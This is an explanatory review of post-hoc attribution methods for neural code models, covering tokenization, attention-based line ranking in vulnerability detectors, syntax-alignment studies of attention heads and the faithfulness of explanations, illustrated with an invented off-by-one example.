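# Post-hoc attribution for neural code models: attention, gradients, input masking and probes

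## Code models, their inputs and what an attribution claims

Post-hoc attribution methods explain single outputs of a trained neural network. Given the network, an input and an output, they assign each part of the input a score for its relevance to that output. Code models are neural networks that take source code as input, produce it, or both. For these models, the scores should show which line led the model to flag a function, or which earlier statement led it to suggest a completion. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 papers on explaining models in software engineering, 14 of them on detecting security flaws.

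Research on code models repeatedly uses five kinds of method. Attention scores reuse weights that the network already computes. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input vectors. Masking deletes or replaces parts of the input and measures the change in the output. A counterfactual edit is a small change to the program that changes the model's prediction. A probe is a separate decoder that does not score the input but tries to recover a property, such as a grammatical relation, from the network's internal vectors.

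### From source text to tokens

Consider a Python function that should add up the numbers in a list:

```python
1  def sum_list(xs):
2      subtotal = 0
3      for i in range(len(xs) + 1):
4          subtotal = subtotal + xs[i]
5      return subtotal
```

Python counts list items from zero, so a list of three has items 0, 1 and 2. The loop on line 3 runs one step too far, so line 4 tries to read item 3 and Python stops with an error. This happens for every list, even an empty one, so line 5 never runs. Programmers call this an off-by-one error, and deleting `+ 1` fixes it. In C the same mistake can read memory past the end of an array, which makes it a security flaw. Suppose a detector, a code model trained to label functions "buggy" or "not buggy", gives this function a probability of 0.94 for "buggy". The detector and all the numbers given for it are invented.

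The detector is a transformer, the architecture behind most current code models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units of text the model reads, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The usual recipe is byte-pair encoding: starting from single characters, an algorithm keeps merging the pieces that most often occur side by side in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token and rarer ones stay in pieces. For the function above the result might look like this (an invented split, leaving out indentation and line breaks):

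```
1  def | sum | _list | ( | xs | ):
2  sub | total | = | 0
3  for | i | in | range | ( | len | ( | xs | ) | + | 1 | ):
4  sub | total | = | sub | total | + | xs | [ | i | ]
5  return | sub | total
```

Python's grammar divides the text differently from the model's tokenizer. A Python parser treats `subtotal` as one identifier, a name chosen by the programmer, but the model receives it as two tokens. The parser treats the `):` at the end of line 3 as two syntactic tokens, which are marks fixed by the language. The bracket closes the call to `range`, and the colon opens the loop body. The model receives `):` as one token, so no attribution method can divide that token's score between the bracket and the colon.

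The mismatch affects models' behaviour. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) rewrote programs without changing their meaning, by adding spaces or changing the style of names, and counted how often nine models' answers flipped between correct and incorrect. For the best performer, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, 6.09 per cent of the rewritten inputs flipped the answer, and under one rewrite rule the rate reached 60 per cent. In one case, adding a space before `factorial` changed the tokens from `.factor` and `ial` to `.` and `factorial`, and the model's translation went from wrong to right. Better tokenizers have helped only a little so far. *LangMAP* (2026) adapts tokenization to each programming language. Across eight tokenizers and nine languages, it moved token boundaries closer to grammatical ones in all 72 combinations, but the share of programmer-defined identifiers that break into several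 tokens fell by only 0.9 percentage points on average.

### Hidden states, syntax tree and data flow

Each token becomes a vector, and the transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes a weighted share of other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. If $H^0$ denotes the input vectors, layer $n$ computes $H^n = \mathrm{transformer}_n(H^{n-1})$. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. CodeBERT, a 2020 model used in much of the attribution work on code, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

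Because of the mixing, the hidden state at `1` no longer reflects only `1` after the first layer, and can also carry information about `len`, `range` or the `xs[i]` on the next line. A result about the hidden state at one position is therefore weaker evidence about the token there than it looks.

Programs also have structure that a row of tokens leaves implicit. A syntax tree shows how a program's parts nest under the language's grammar. This is the part for `range(len(xs) + 1)`, slightly simplified:

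```
call
├─ range
└─ +
   ├─ call
   │  ├─ len
   │  └─ xs
   └─ 1
```

In the token row `+` stands beside a bracket. In the tree it joins the whole call `len(xs)` to the number `1`.

A data-flow graph links each variable use to the places its value comes from. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) builds one by parsing the program, taking the variables at the leaves of the syntax tree as nodes, and drawing an edge to each assigned variable from every variable in the expression assigned to it. In the running example, the `i` in `xs[i]` on line 4 takes its value from the `i` on line 3, which takes its values from `range(len(xs) + 1)`. Through this link, the wrong bound on line 3 causes the crash on line 4, so it is not obvious which line an ideal attribution should favour.

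Guo and colleagues gave their model the graph as an extra input. Most code models get only the tokens, but probes can test whether their hidden states encode the tree and the graph anyway.

### The target score

The step after the last layer depends on the task. A classifier, such as the detector, turns the final hidden states into one score per label for the whole program. A generator turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again, so a thirty-token repair takes thirty runs.

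An attribution explains a single number, the target score. For the detector, the natural choice is the probability of "buggy" or its logarithm. An attribution is a claim that a part of the input has relevance *r* for a given model, input and target score. The claim does not cover other functions or how the model "understands" loops in general.

Generators force a choice. As Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inseq*, a software library for attribution, a classifier yields one score per input token, while a generator yields a matrix with an entry for every pair of input token and output step. Tokens generated earlier join the inputs as the process goes on. *ReAGent* (2024) likewise computes a separate distribution of importance for each predicted token. To get one number for the whole output, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of all output tokens:

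$$\mathrm{SLP}(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ the output token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the output so far.

Aggregating relevance over steps can hide an important finding. In an invented example, a generator repairs a function in thirty tokens. The faulty `1` has a relevance of 0.60 at the step where the model closes the bracket instead of writing `+ 1`, and zero at every other step, while `def` has a relevance of 0.05 at every step. Averaged over the thirty steps, `1` gets 0.02 and `def` gets 0.05. Summing gives 0.60 and 1.50, which leaves the order unchanged because both tokens are scored over the same number of steps. Analysing only the step where the model closes the bracket avoids this problem. The attribution target can also be the difference between two continuations, here `):` and `+`, an option that Sarti and colleagues also support.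 Inputs that raise both continuations equally then cancel out, and the remaining inputs help explain why the model wrote one rather than the other.

### From token scores to identifiers and lines

Programmers think in names and lines, so someone has to merge the token scores into scores for those units. In an invented example for the detector's "buggy" output, `1` on line 3 scores 0.25, `+` scores 0.20 and the line's other ten tokens score 0.03 each. On line 5, `return` scores 0.01, `sub` 0.14 and `total` 0.12. With similar invented scores for the other lines, the totals are as follows.

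| Line | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `def sum_list(xs):` | 6 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| 2 `subtotal = 0` | 4 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| 3 `for i in range(len(xs) + 1):` | 12 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 4 `subtotal = subtotal + xs[i]` | 10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 5 `return subtotal` | 3 | 0.27 | 0.090 |

The sum ranks the buggy line first, while the mean ranks `return subtotal` first, even though that line never runs. But the sum favours long lines. If `+` and `1` are set to 0.03 like their neighbours, no token on line 3 stands out, yet the line's sum is still 0.36 because it has twelve tokens. That puts it second, ahead of line 5. Its mean drops to 0.03, which puts it fourth. The mean favours short lines and dilutes one strong token in a long line.

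Identifiers have the same problem. Summing the scores of the two tokens in `subtotal` on line 5 gives 0.26, which is higher than the score for `1`, but averaging them gives 0.13, which is clearly lower. If the programmer had named the variable `s`, the sum would include only one token. Adding up all four occurrences of `subtotal` in the function would favour it further, just because it appears often.

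Published work uses both sums and means. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) sums token scores over each line, as does *Where's the Bug?* (2025) before ranking lines by suspicion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which deals with sentences of ordinary text, takes the mean. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) sums over the tokens of an input passage and averages over the tokens of the output. Line rankings built on sums should be compared with a ranking by line length.

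Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, use coarser groupings, mapping tokens to categories such as identifiers, loops and punctuation. For a generator with 110 million parameters, median scores rose from below 0.012 per token to about 0.06 or 0.07 per category, and entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, fell by roughly half. They take the fall as evidence that the categories capture real structure, but the evidence is weak because sorting many items into a few categories tends to lower entropy whatever the categories are.

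### Faithful and plausible

Suppose an attribution for the detector's 0.94 highlights `+ 1`, which any programmer would accept because it causes the crash. The output could still depend mainly on the name `subtotal`. In that case, renaming it to `acc` everywhere might lower the probability of "buggy" to 0.20, even though the function still crashes. If `+ 1` were deleted instead and the original name kept, the probability might stay at 0.93 with the bug gone (both numbers are invented).

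The highlighted `+ 1` was plausible, meaning that it matched what a person would consider relevant, but it was not faithful, because the model's output does not depend on it. An attribution that put its weight on `sub` and `total` would have been faithful, even though it would have looked like a malfunction. The high score of `return subtotal` in the table may therefore not be an error.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, adopt this distinction from earlier work and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as does *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Researchers often measure plausibility by how much an explanation overlaps with passages that people have highlighted, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations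 with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, but this overlap cannot establish faithfulness.

Real detectors behave like the invented one. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) tested a CodeBERT detector on a C function with a memory leak, which it labelled vulnerable with probability 0.95. They then renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, names typical of harmless functions in the training data. The leak remained, but the probability fell to 0.23. Random renaming had little effect across their test sets. On one of them, CodeBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.61 after random renaming but fell to 0.52 when the new names were chosen from the five most frequent in the opposite class. So a detector may depend heavily on names even if random renaming barely changes its score.

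Detectors did no better on the opposite test, which removes the flaw and keeps the rest of the code. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on ten classes of flaw, including off-by-one errors. On average, the detectors still labelled the code "vulnerable" after about 84 per cent of the edits that removed the flaw.

Pintore and colleagues show a function that a CodeBERT detector correctly labels vulnerable, but lines 3 and 5 score highest while the flaw is on line 4. The detector may rely on the wrong lines, or the attribution method may misidentify the lines it relies on. The attribution map alone cannot show which explanation is right; that requires changing the program and running the detector again.

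The detectors in these experiments are mostly small models from the early 2020s, but later large language models also depend on names. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that renaming variables, methods and classes hurt vulnerability detection in most of the models tested, which included open and closed ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced names with placeholders such as `var0` or with names from an unrelated snippet. Performance generally fell, and the models' answers often shifted towards the meaning of the misleading names. The effect was smaller in a control task where nearby code was enough to give the answer. The four largest models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all date from 2024, so the size of the effect in the leading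 models of 2026 is still an open question.

### Access to the model

The methods differ in what they need from the model. Tantithamthavorn, Cito and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for SE*, divide them into white-box techniques, which use a model's internals, and black-box techniques, which change the input and observe the output. Attention scores need the attention weights from each head. Gradient methods need the parameters and a backward pass through the whole network, which takes extra computation and memory. Probes need hidden states for many programs to fit the decoder. Masking and counterfactual edits need only outputs, but the model has to run again for every changed input.

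Methods that use only a model's outputs still need different levels of access. A counterfactual edit needs only the predicted label, because it tests whether the label changes. Masking works best with a probability, which reveals smaller effects. Methods for generators need more access. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure a deletion by how far it lowers the probability of the *original* output, so the model must be able to score a given text, not just report probabilities for the text it generates. If a service returns only text, one can still count how often the answer changes over repeated runs, but this is slower and less precise.

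Outsiders can reach closed commercial models only through a vendor's interface, so they cannot use attention, gradients or probes unless the vendor grants special access. They can still rename identifiers in the input, as Shen and colleagues did with two GPT models. That study measured the joint effect of all the renamed identifiers and did not score individual tokens. Claims about attention patterns or hidden states come from models with open weights. Anyone who applies them to a closed model is assuming that they hold there, which outsiders can check only indirectly, through the model's outputs.

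## Attention weights as indicators of relevance

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 for how much one token draws on another, so the weights look like relevance scores. Security researchers have used them to locate the flawed line in a function, and others have taken them as evidence that code models learn grammar.

### From a matrix per head to a score per token

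In each layer, an attention head multiplies every incoming hidden state $h_i$ by three learned matrices. This gives token $i$ a query $q_i = h_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = h_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = h_i W_V$. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

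Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing with that dimension. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The head outputs the weighted sum $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

With the invented token split used earlier, `sum_list` has 35 tokens. One head therefore produces 35 × 35 = 1,225 weights, and the 144 heads of CodeBERT produce 176,400. An attribution needs only one score for each of the 35 tokens, so most of the weights must be summed or discarded, and the result depends on how this is done.

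This example uses one attention head and three tokens from line 3, with invented weights. Each row shows how much one token attends to the token in each column.

| | `range` | `+` | `1` | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| `+` | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| `1` | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The denominator in the formula makes every row sum to 1, so the row sums carry no information. The column sums vary from token to token and measure how much attention each token receives.

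The direction of the sum is easy to reverse in notation. Pintore and colleagues' printed relevance formula for their vulnerability detectors adds up the weights along the row and then over the heads. Read literally, it gives every token in a 12-head layer a score of 12. The line totals for `sum_list` would then be 144 for line 3, 120 for line 4, 72 for line 1, 48 for line 2 and 36 for line 5, which ranks the lines only by their number of tokens. They describe relevance in the text as attention assigned *to* a token, so the printed indices are probably a mistake that isn't in their code.

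Column sums also have a fixed total. With 35 tokens, each head's attention weights sum to 35, so a token's score can fall simply because another token receives more attention.

The next choice is which heads to include. If one head out of twelve links `xs[i]` to `+` with a weight of 0.6 and the other eleven assign the pair zero weight, the average is 0.05, which hides a head that might have been informative. Using only that head avoids the dilution, but analysts need a reason to choose it other than that it gives the result they wanted.

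Layers matter at least as much. In the first layer, the tokens' representations have not yet been mixed, so the weights depend only on the tokens and their positions. In the last layer, most rows of weights go unused. CodeBERT adds a marker at each end of the input, and a classifier built on it typically uses only the start marker's final hidden state. For `sum_list`, a column sum over the last layer therefore includes 37 rows, 36 of which cannot affect the output.

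Attention weights also do not depend on which output score one wants to explain. If a detector gives "buggy" a probability of 0.94 and "not buggy" 0.06, it produces the same attention matrices for both. Because the weights are never negative, they cannot show whether a token pushed the output towards "buggy" or away from it.

Generators add a bias of their own. Most of them read from left to right, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Early tokens are therefore visible to more rows. Suppose that a generator has no preferences whatsoever and each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. The column sum of token $j$ in an input of $n$ tokens is then

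$$\sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

For `sum_list`, the attention received is 4.15 for `def`, 0.55 for the faulty `1` and 0.03 for the last token. A ranking by attention received would therefore put `def` first, even though the generator's attention was spread evenly at every position.

Column sums over the input measure how much attention each token received while the model processed the function. To explain an output token, it makes more sense to use the row for the position from which the model predicted that token. If the generator is repairing `sum_list` and closes the bracket where `+ 1` used to be, the relevant row belongs to the token just before the closing bracket. The weights in that row sum to 1 across the input tokens, so they can be compared with each other directly. As with any attribution for a generator, averaging these rows over a whole repair can hide the one step of interest.

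### Ranking lines by attention

The best-known application to code is *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022), a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not. When LineVul labels a function vulnerable, it also ranks the function's lines. It sums the attention weights from the 12 encoder blocks into one score per token, adds up the token scores in each line, and sorts the lines from highest to lowest. The paper does not specify whether the token scores are row or column sums, but only column sums would give different tokens different scores.

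Fu and Tantithamthavorn reason that the tokens that contributed most to the prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. This assumes both that the attention a token receives measures its contribution to the prediction and that the detector made its prediction because of the flaw. Either assumption could fail while the other holds. The invented detector for `sum_list` violates the second because it relied on the name `subtotal`, so even a perfect measure of contribution would highlight that name instead of the bug.

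LineVul placed at least one labelled line in its top ten for 65 per cent of the correctly detected functions, compared with 52 to 58 per cent for gradient-type methods on the same detector. These figures measure agreement with labels, and both assumptions could still be somewhat wrong.

Summing token scores over a line favours long lines, and this bias can be worse for attention than for scores that may be negative, because attention weights cannot cancel each other out. If every token in an encoder spreads its attention evenly, every column of the attention matrix sums to 1, so a line's score equals its number of tokens.

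Later work applied the same idea to large language models. *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Localization* (2024) presents LOVA, a system that tracks how attention weights change when the model focuses on particular lines. Its hypothesis is that vulnerable lines naturally attract higher attention because they influence the output more. The reported F1 scores are up to 5.3 times those of existing approaches based on language models, and up to 14.6 times for smart contracts. Gains of that size suggest that changes in attention contain usable information about where flaws are, but they do not confirm that influence on the output is what attracts the attention. A line could attract attention because it is unusual, without having much effect on the output.

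By 2025, at least some researchers in vulnerability detection had become wary of relying on attention alone. Pintore and colleagues sum the attention scores across the heads of one chosen layer, but they warn that syntax and token position can bias these scores, so they also use two other attribution methods.

### Does attention follow the syntax tree?

Researchers have separately studied whether attention weights connect tokens that belong together in the program. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) examined CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on Python, Java and PHP, using 5,000 snippets sampled from the training data. They count two tokens as related if the tokens have the same parent in the syntax tree. On line 3 of `sum_list`, `for` and `in` are related because both are children of the loop's node, but `for` and `xs` are not related.

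For each head, Wan and colleagues then compute the share of strong weights that connect related tokens:

$$p_\alpha(f) = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > \theta]\, f(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > \theta]}$$

The sums run over all snippets $c$ and all token pairs. $f$ is 1 for related tokens and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the threshold above which a weight counts as strong. The study sets $\theta$ to 0.3, following earlier work, and leaves the effect of that choice to future work. It also excludes heads with fewer than 100 strong weights and all attention to the start and end markers.

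CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, reached 67.25 per cent, and GraphCodeBERT's best, in layer 12, reached 59 per cent. Wan and colleagues conclude that attention aligns strongly with the syntax tree, especially in the deeper layers.

To check whether a head might only be tracking positions, the researchers measured variability, which is how far a weight between two positions departs, on average, from its mean over many snippets. A head that always attends to the next token has low variability, whatever the code. They found such a head in layer 2 of CodeBERT, while the best-aligned head in layer 11 responded to content.

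The score is a form of precision: it measures how many of the strong weights fall on related pairs, not how many related pairs receive a strong weight. A head whose only strong weight in a program ran from `for` to `in` would score 100 per cent while missing every other relation. These figures are also the maximum over 144 heads, and 67 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often any two tokens that close together share a parent.

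### The threshold of 0.3

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested a wider set of models, with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, on 3,000 Python programs. For each attention head, they built a graph with an edge wherever a weight passed the threshold, and compared it with the program's syntax tree and data-flow graph. Besides precision, they computed recall (the share of the program's relations that appear in the head's graph) and the F-score.

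A threshold of 0.3 gave high precision but very low recall, and discarded more than 99.5 per cent of attention values. In CodeBERT, 59.13 per cent of values were effectively zero, 39.25 per cent lay below 0.05, 1.48 per cent between 0.05 and 0.3, and only 0.14 per cent above 0.3. The F-score of most heads peaked at 0.05, the threshold Anand and colleagues adopted for the rest of their study.

The 99.5 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so at most three weights in a row can exceed 0.3. In a program of 500 tokens, a threshold of 0.3 therefore discards at least 99.4 per cent of the weights, whatever the model has learned. Anand and colleagues' own threshold of 0.05 still discards over 98 per cent of CodeBERT's values.

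The limit of three strong weights per row explains the low recall, though. A token with ten relatives in the syntax tree cannot give all of them a strong weight, so a head that spread its attention over exactly the right tokens would fail the test. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raises the limit to 19. A fixed threshold is also stricter in longer programs, since the average weight is 0.1 in a ten-token snippet and 0.002 in a 500-token one.

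Anand and colleagues also report that the heads with the best precision often do little more than attend to the next token, which is usually a syntactic relative. The heads with the best F-score have more varied patterns. This is a weaker criticism of Wan and colleagues than the one about recall, because a footnote in the earlier paper excludes pairs that are adjacent in the text from the relation. For example, `for` and `in` count, but `for` and `i` do not. Attending to the next token therefore could not have raised their scores.

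Changing the threshold and the way heads were selected also reversed a finding. Wan and colleagues saw the strongest alignment in the last layers of CodeBERT. Anand and colleagues, who compared the heads with the best F-scores, saw alignment decline in the deeper layers of encoder-only models such as CodeBERT, though not in encoder-decoder models. Because the result depends on the threshold and the selection rule, claims that syntax resides in a particular layer should be made with caution.

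At an attention threshold of 0.05, the best heads recovered about 30 to 40 per cent of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations. Anand and colleagues infer that attention does not encode most relations between code tokens. But these figures are for the single best head in each layer, and several heads together may recover more. Two heads that each recover 35 per cent of the relations would together recover 70 per cent if they specialised in different ones, and specialisation is the usual reason given for having several heads.

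### Links between keywords and names

Their most specific finding is that attention heads tend to miss links between syntactic tokens and identifiers. In one example, `if` attends to the related keyword `is`, but not to the related identifier `ignore`. To measure this across programs, they compared each head's graph with the program's full syntax graph and with a reduced version that contains only relations among syntactic tokens. They used graph edit distance, the number of edges one must add or delete to turn one graph into the other. The distance per node was 1.5 to 2 times as large for the full graph as for the reduced one.

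They argue that the distance would have fallen if the head's graph had contained the additional edges. That is right, but each additional edge raises the distance by 1 if the graph lacks it and lowers it by 1 if the graph has it, so an increase shows only that more than half of them are missing. It is fair to call the edges "largely missing", but the measurement doesn't show that they are "not encoded".

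Tokenization may account for part of the gap. Both studies work with whole words, and when the tokenizer has split a word, both average the weights of its pieces. Suppose `=` on line 2 gives a weight of 0.04 to `sub` and 0.04 to `total` (invented numbers). The average, 0.04, falls below the threshold, so the link to `subtotal` is lost, whereas the sum, 0.08, would have kept it. Keywords and brackets are rarely split, but identifiers often are, so averaging tends to weaken the links that turned out to be missing. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that merging pieces can cause minor discrepancies. It would be worth checking how minor these are for identifiers with four or five pieces.

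Surprisingly, the larger 3.7-billion-parameter CodeGen barely encoded code relations in its deeper layers, and fine-tuned models did no better than the smaller pre-trained ones. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, whose later version includes StarCoder and CodeLlama, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied a similar question without using a threshold. For a given piece of code, they split all other tokens into those with a semantic relation to it and those without, and compared the total attention each group receives. A head counts as a "semantic attention head" if the related group gets significantly more.

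For data dependency, 133 of CodeBERT's 144 heads qualified on a Java dataset and 115 on a C/C++ dataset. For control dependency, where one statement decides whether another runs, 65 and 93 heads qualified. No heads qualified for control dependency in StarCoder, CodeLlama or the decoder of CodeT5+, but in the encoder of CodeT5+, 199 of 384 heads did on the Java dataset and 252 on the C/C++ dataset. Ma and colleagues suggest that encoders capture the overall structure, while decoders mainly capture the information needed to predict the next token.

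The zeros are striking, but the measure compares total attention, so the sizes of the two groups affect the result. If 5 tokens are related and 30 are not, even attention gives the related group a seventh of the total, and a head counts only if it gives the average related token more than six times the attention of the average unrelated one. For data dependency on the C/C++ set, 1,892 of StarCoder's 1,920 heads qualified, so there the measure can hardly identify specialised heads. CodeLlama had 100 qualifying heads on Java and 977 on C/C++, although the paper gives only 960 heads for the whole model. The results for the three larger models rest on only 100 inputs, compared with more than 10,000 for the smaller ones, so they justify little beyond looking at decoders separately.

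### From missing links to missing understanding

The value of the expression after an `if` or `for` determines whether the body runs. The keywords do not attend to the identifiers in that expression, and in Anand and colleagues' analysis, the hidden states do not separate common forms of expression. They conclude that the model does not understand how to evaluate the expression. They argue that it therefore cannot follow the path of execution or fully understand what the program does, and suggest that this may be a fundamental limitation of the transformer on coding tasks.

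In the running example, information about `xs` can reach `for` through a third token even if no head gives `xs` a weight above 0.05 in the row for `for`. This is possible because transformers have multiple layers. In one layer, `range` might attend to `xs` with a weight of 0.5, and in the next, `for` might attend to `range` with a weight of 0.4 (these weights are again invented). The hidden state at `for` would then contain information about `xs`.

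Many weak weights can also have as much combined effect as a strong one. For example, twenty weights of 0.04 make up 80 per cent of a token's attention, but all fall below the threshold.

A model could also work out the loop's bound at the closing bracket, or at `xs[i]` on line 4, where the bound matters, instead of at the keyword. A generator that reads from left to right has to do this, because `for` comes before `range(len(xs) + 1)` and cannot attend to any part of it. The same is true of `if` and its condition in Python. In such a model, a missing link from the keyword to the expression reflects reading order. If a comparison counts each related pair in both directions, the model cannot form half of the links, which might be part of the reason the decoder-only CodeGen did so poorly.

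Anand and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. CodeRL, a version of CodeT5 trained further with feedback from test cases, generates code significantly better than CodeT5, but its attention encodes no more of the program's relations. They attribute this kind of gap to memorised code and shortcuts, which may well be true for benchmarks whose solutions have leaked into the training data. The simpler reading is that alignment between attention and the syntax tree is a poor measure of what a model can do with code.

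Missing attention links therefore do not show that a model lacks understanding. Some of these models, which date from 2020 to 2023 and are small by later standards, may still lack it. Testing this would require a different experiment, such as changing a loop's condition and checking whether the output changes accordingly, or blocking the supposed route inside the network and checking what the model can no longer do. A claim about transformers in general would need evidence from far more models than these.

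### A weight is not a contribution

Attention weights are an incomplete measure of how information flows through a head, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector and these vectors differ in length. Suppose the start marker has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while the `+` on line 3 has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The start marker adds a vector of length 0.08 to the result, and the `+` adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long. A map of the weights would therefore highlight the start marker, while a map of the contributions would highlight the `+`.

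Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, applied this argument, which Kobayashi and colleagues had made in 2020 for models of ordinary language, to CodeBERT. They rewrite the output of an attention layer so that the two factors appear separately:

$$y_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{j} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, f^{(h)}(x_j), \qquad f^{(h)}(x) = x\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the incoming vector of token $j$, $h$ runs over the heads, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s part of the layer's output matrix. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ through one head is the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and its length is the norm $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

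On 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets, the start and end markers received more attention on average than any category of code token. The start marker received the most in layers 2 to 4, but attention to it dropped around layers 5 to 7 and the end marker overtook it. When contributions were measured by their norm instead of by attention weight, both markers ranked below identifiers and special symbols. Weight and vector length often offset each other.

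Saad and Sharma's explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1 even when a head finds nothing useful in the input. The head then puts its attention on a marker whose vector is close to zero, and so adds almost nothing. Such tokens are now called "attention sinks". *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) describes the same behaviour in large transformers generally. According to the paper, high attention and near-zero value vectors reinforce each other during training, and the resulting pattern harms both interpretability and performance. The paper proposes a gate that lets a head switch itself off without needing such a token.

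If every token gives 60 per cent of its attention to the start marker, only 40 per cent is left for the code, and small differences in how heads use the marker can change how the lines rank. A method that splits tokens at line breaks has to remove the marker first, or the marker's entire score goes to line 1. Removing the sink is harder when it is an ordinary token, such as a delimiter or the first token of the input. In a generator without a start marker, that first token would be the `def` of `sum_list`, which already benefits from being visible to every row.

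Saad and Sharma also repeated the comparison with the syntax tree, using Wan and colleagues' measure on the Python snippets. The contributions usually aligned better with the tree than the bare weights did. For the best head in layer 2, alignment was 83.4 per cent with the contributions and 54.8 with the bare weights. The corresponding figures were 76.7 and 38.8 in layer 4, and 48.1 and 37.4 in layer 12. The bare weights aligned slightly better in layers 3 and 7. For layer 10 the paper gives two conflicting pairs of numbers, with the contributions higher in one and the bare weights higher in the other.

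The improvement in the early layers is large enough to take seriously, but the measure is again precision alone, with the same threshold of 0.3. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to lie between 0 and 1 before applying it. A rescaled norm of 0.3 is not equivalent to a 30 per cent share of a token's attention, so the two thresholds may select very different numbers of pairs. Comparing norms and attention weights at equal numbers of selected pairs would be cleaner.

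Norms also don't show when two long contributions point in opposite directions and cancel in the layer's sum. They leave out each token's own vector, which the layer passes on unchanged alongside the attention output, so much of what ends up at a position may never have been multiplied by an attention weight. Norms correct weights only within one layer and don't link them to the target score. Even a long contribution is irrelevant to the 0.94 for "buggy" if later layers don't use its direction.

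### "Attention is not explanation"

Natural language processing researchers debated these questions in 2019, before the code models discussed here existed. Jain and Wallace started the debate with *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer to classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if attention explained the outputs, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the outputs.

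Neither held up well. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also construct weights that were as different as possible from the originals yet gave nearly the same prediction. Suppose the detector returns 0.94 for `sum_list` with its attention on `+ 1`, and returns 0.94 again when someone moves the attention to `return`. It is then hard to maintain that attention to `+ 1` explains the original score.

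Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), intervened on the weights more directly. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. But changing the decision often required removing a great many top-ranked items, and gradient-based rankings could change it with fewer removals. They considered attention a noisy and unreliable indicator of importance.

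Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objecting mainly to the constructed weights. A trained network computes its attention from its parameters, so nobody can choose the weights freely for each input. Finding other weights that give the same output therefore does not show that the network could have produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that two different explanations of the same decision can both be adequate, depending on what the explanation is for.

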